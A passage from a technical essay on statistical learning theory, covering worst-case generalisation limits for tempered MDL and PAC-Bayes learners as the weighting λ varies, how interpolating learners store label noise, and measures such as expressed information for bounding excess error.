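with both terms in bits and ê(Q) at most ½. The first term is about the length of a message that says which training labels Q gets wrong. At λ = 1, a bit of training error costs as much as a bit of divergence, and a smaller λ favours a closer fit. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025), covered single classifiers under a discrete prior.

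Suppose that some distribution Q* over classifiers has true error L* and a divergence from the prior of at most 10. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds kl(ê(Q)‖e(Q)) by KL(Q‖P)/n, apart from small terms. Multiplying by λ and adding H(ê(Q)) turns the right-hand side into the learner's own objective divided by n, which is at most the value for Q*. In the limit,

λ kl(ê(Q)‖e(Q)) + H(ê(Q)) ≤ H(L*).

The true error is therefore at most the largest e for which some training error between 0 and ½ satisfies this inequality. For λ ≤ 1, the largest e occurs at zero training error and equals 1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ). For λ > 1, it occurs at a nonzero training error and has to be found numerically. For each λ, Zhu and colleagues construct a prior and a distribution for which the true error comes arbitrarily close to this limit, so the limit is exact in the worst case. For L* = 10%, the limits are as follows.

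| λ | Worst-case limit of the true error | Training error in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0% |
| 1 | 27.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 11.0% | 9.0% |

As λ goes to 0, the worst-case limiting error goes to 100%, which is worse than guessing. To guarantee that the error approaches L*, λ must grow with n, but more slowly than n/log n. The best choice is about √(n/(KL(Q*‖P) + log₂ n)), which is about 21 for 10,000 examples and a divergence of 10 bits. If λ exceeds 10n, the learner stays too close to the prior and its error can approach 50%.

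The value λ = 1 matters because it corresponds to a standard Bayesian procedure that estimates the noise level from the data. Zhu and colleagues show that the same worst-case failure occurs under any prior on the noise level that does not change with n, including for the full Bayesian posterior. It is not yet known whether the matching upper limits also hold for the full posterior.

### Why the two results agree

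In the worst case, each input is an infinite sequence of bits, and classifier h_i outputs bit i as its prediction of the label. Bit 0 differs from the label with probability L*, and h_0 has a prior probability of 10%. Each remaining bit differs from the label with a higher probability L′, independently of the other bits given the label. The prior probability of h_i falls off slightly faster than 1/i.

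Each of these bad classifiers fits all n labels with probability (1−L′)^n, so the first that does has an index of about (1−L′)^(−n) and a divergence of about n log₂(1/(1−L′)) bits. Encoding the training errors of the good classifier h_0 takes nH(L*) bits. The learner selects the bad classifier when λ log₂(1/(1−L′)) is below H(L*). For small λ, this holds for almost any L′.

This prior contains no version of h_0 with a few flipped outputs, so a learner can fit the noise only by picking a poor classifier that happens to match the training labels. With L′ = 90%, the negative log of the version space's prior mass is about 2.3 nats per example. The PAC-Bayes bound is therefore about 90%, which matches the true error but is too high to be useful.

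If part of the prior goes to classifiers that reverse h_0 at random inputs, the error drops to 18%, because these classifiers need 0.325 nats per example to fit the noise and so make up nearly all of the version space. The 28% figure therefore depends on an assumption about the prior, unlike the 100% figure, which allows any prior.

Memorising takes few extra bits, which also explains why the formula for λ = 1 reappears. Memorising the errors makes any classifier with training error ê consistent using about nH(ê) more bits, and nH(ê) is exactly the penalty for errors at λ = 1. Zhu and Srebro observe that the shortest consistent program, which corresponds to λ = 0, therefore has the guarantee that an arbitrary prior has at λ = 1.

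Even when memorising takes few nats, 28% is the best guarantee that holds for arbitrary priors and distributions. If the bad bits have L′ = 27%, matching the labels by luck takes 0.315 nats per example. This is less than flipping the outputs of h_0 takes, so the bad classifiers dominate again and the error is 27%.

In these examples, L* is the error of the best classifier to which the prior gives noticeable weight. It is higher than the Bayes risk, which is zero because many bits together reveal the label. When the noise is independent of the input, the rule with λ = 1 does better. Its error eventually reaches L* for any fixed prior and distribution, but no single rate holds for all priors and distributions. Zhu and Srebro's uniform guarantee is 2L*(1−L*).

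### What would close the gap

For a learner that has fitted random label noise, PAC-Bayes can guarantee an error below that of guessing if the prior is chosen so that memorising adds little to the KL divergence, but it cannot guarantee the Bayes risk. Some interpolating learners, such as the weighted neighbour rule, do reach the Bayes risk. However, these benign learners store as much noise as tempered ones, which do not reach it, and all of that noise adds to the KL divergence.

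Nikolaou measures how much of the stored noise affects new predictions. This measure, the expressed information at an input x, is the entropy of the learner's prediction at x over repeated draws of the training set. It is zero if every training set leads to the same prediction. Nikolaou proves upper and lower bounds on the excess over the Bayes risk in terms of this entropy and a term for inputs where the learner's most common prediction is wrong.

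In the earlier test with eight-valued and irrelevant features, every interpolating learner stores about 2,437 bits of label noise. One looks up the memorised label for a training input and, for any other input, takes a vote among training examples with the same value of the informative feature. It expresses 0.007 bits, and its error rate is 0.1 percentage points above the best classifier's. The nearest-neighbour rule expresses 0.64 bits, and its error rate is 12.5 points above.

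Expressed information describes a learner over many training sets, and the practical estimate compares two copies trained on separate halves of the data. Nikolaou uses it to choose between learners. It is not yet a certificate, which would bound the error of one learner with probability 1−δ.

An interpolating classifier f can be given a partial certificate if we also have a simple classifier h and some fresh unlabelled inputs. The true error of f is at most the true error of h plus the probability that f and h disagree. Suppose h takes 100 bits to describe and errs on 10% of 10,000 training examples. The PAC-Bayes theorem then bounds its true error at about 14%. If f and h disagree on 1% of 10,000 fresh inputs, the bound for f is about 15%. However, anyone who has such an h could deploy it instead of f.

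Closing the gap would take a theorem that does not use h and that bounds, with probability 1−δ, how often memorised labels change the deployed classifier's predictions on fresh inputs. Bartlett and Long's theorem, although it concerns regression, suggests that the fitted predictor alone will not contain enough information for such a bound. The bound would probably need the training sample or additional unlabelled inputs.
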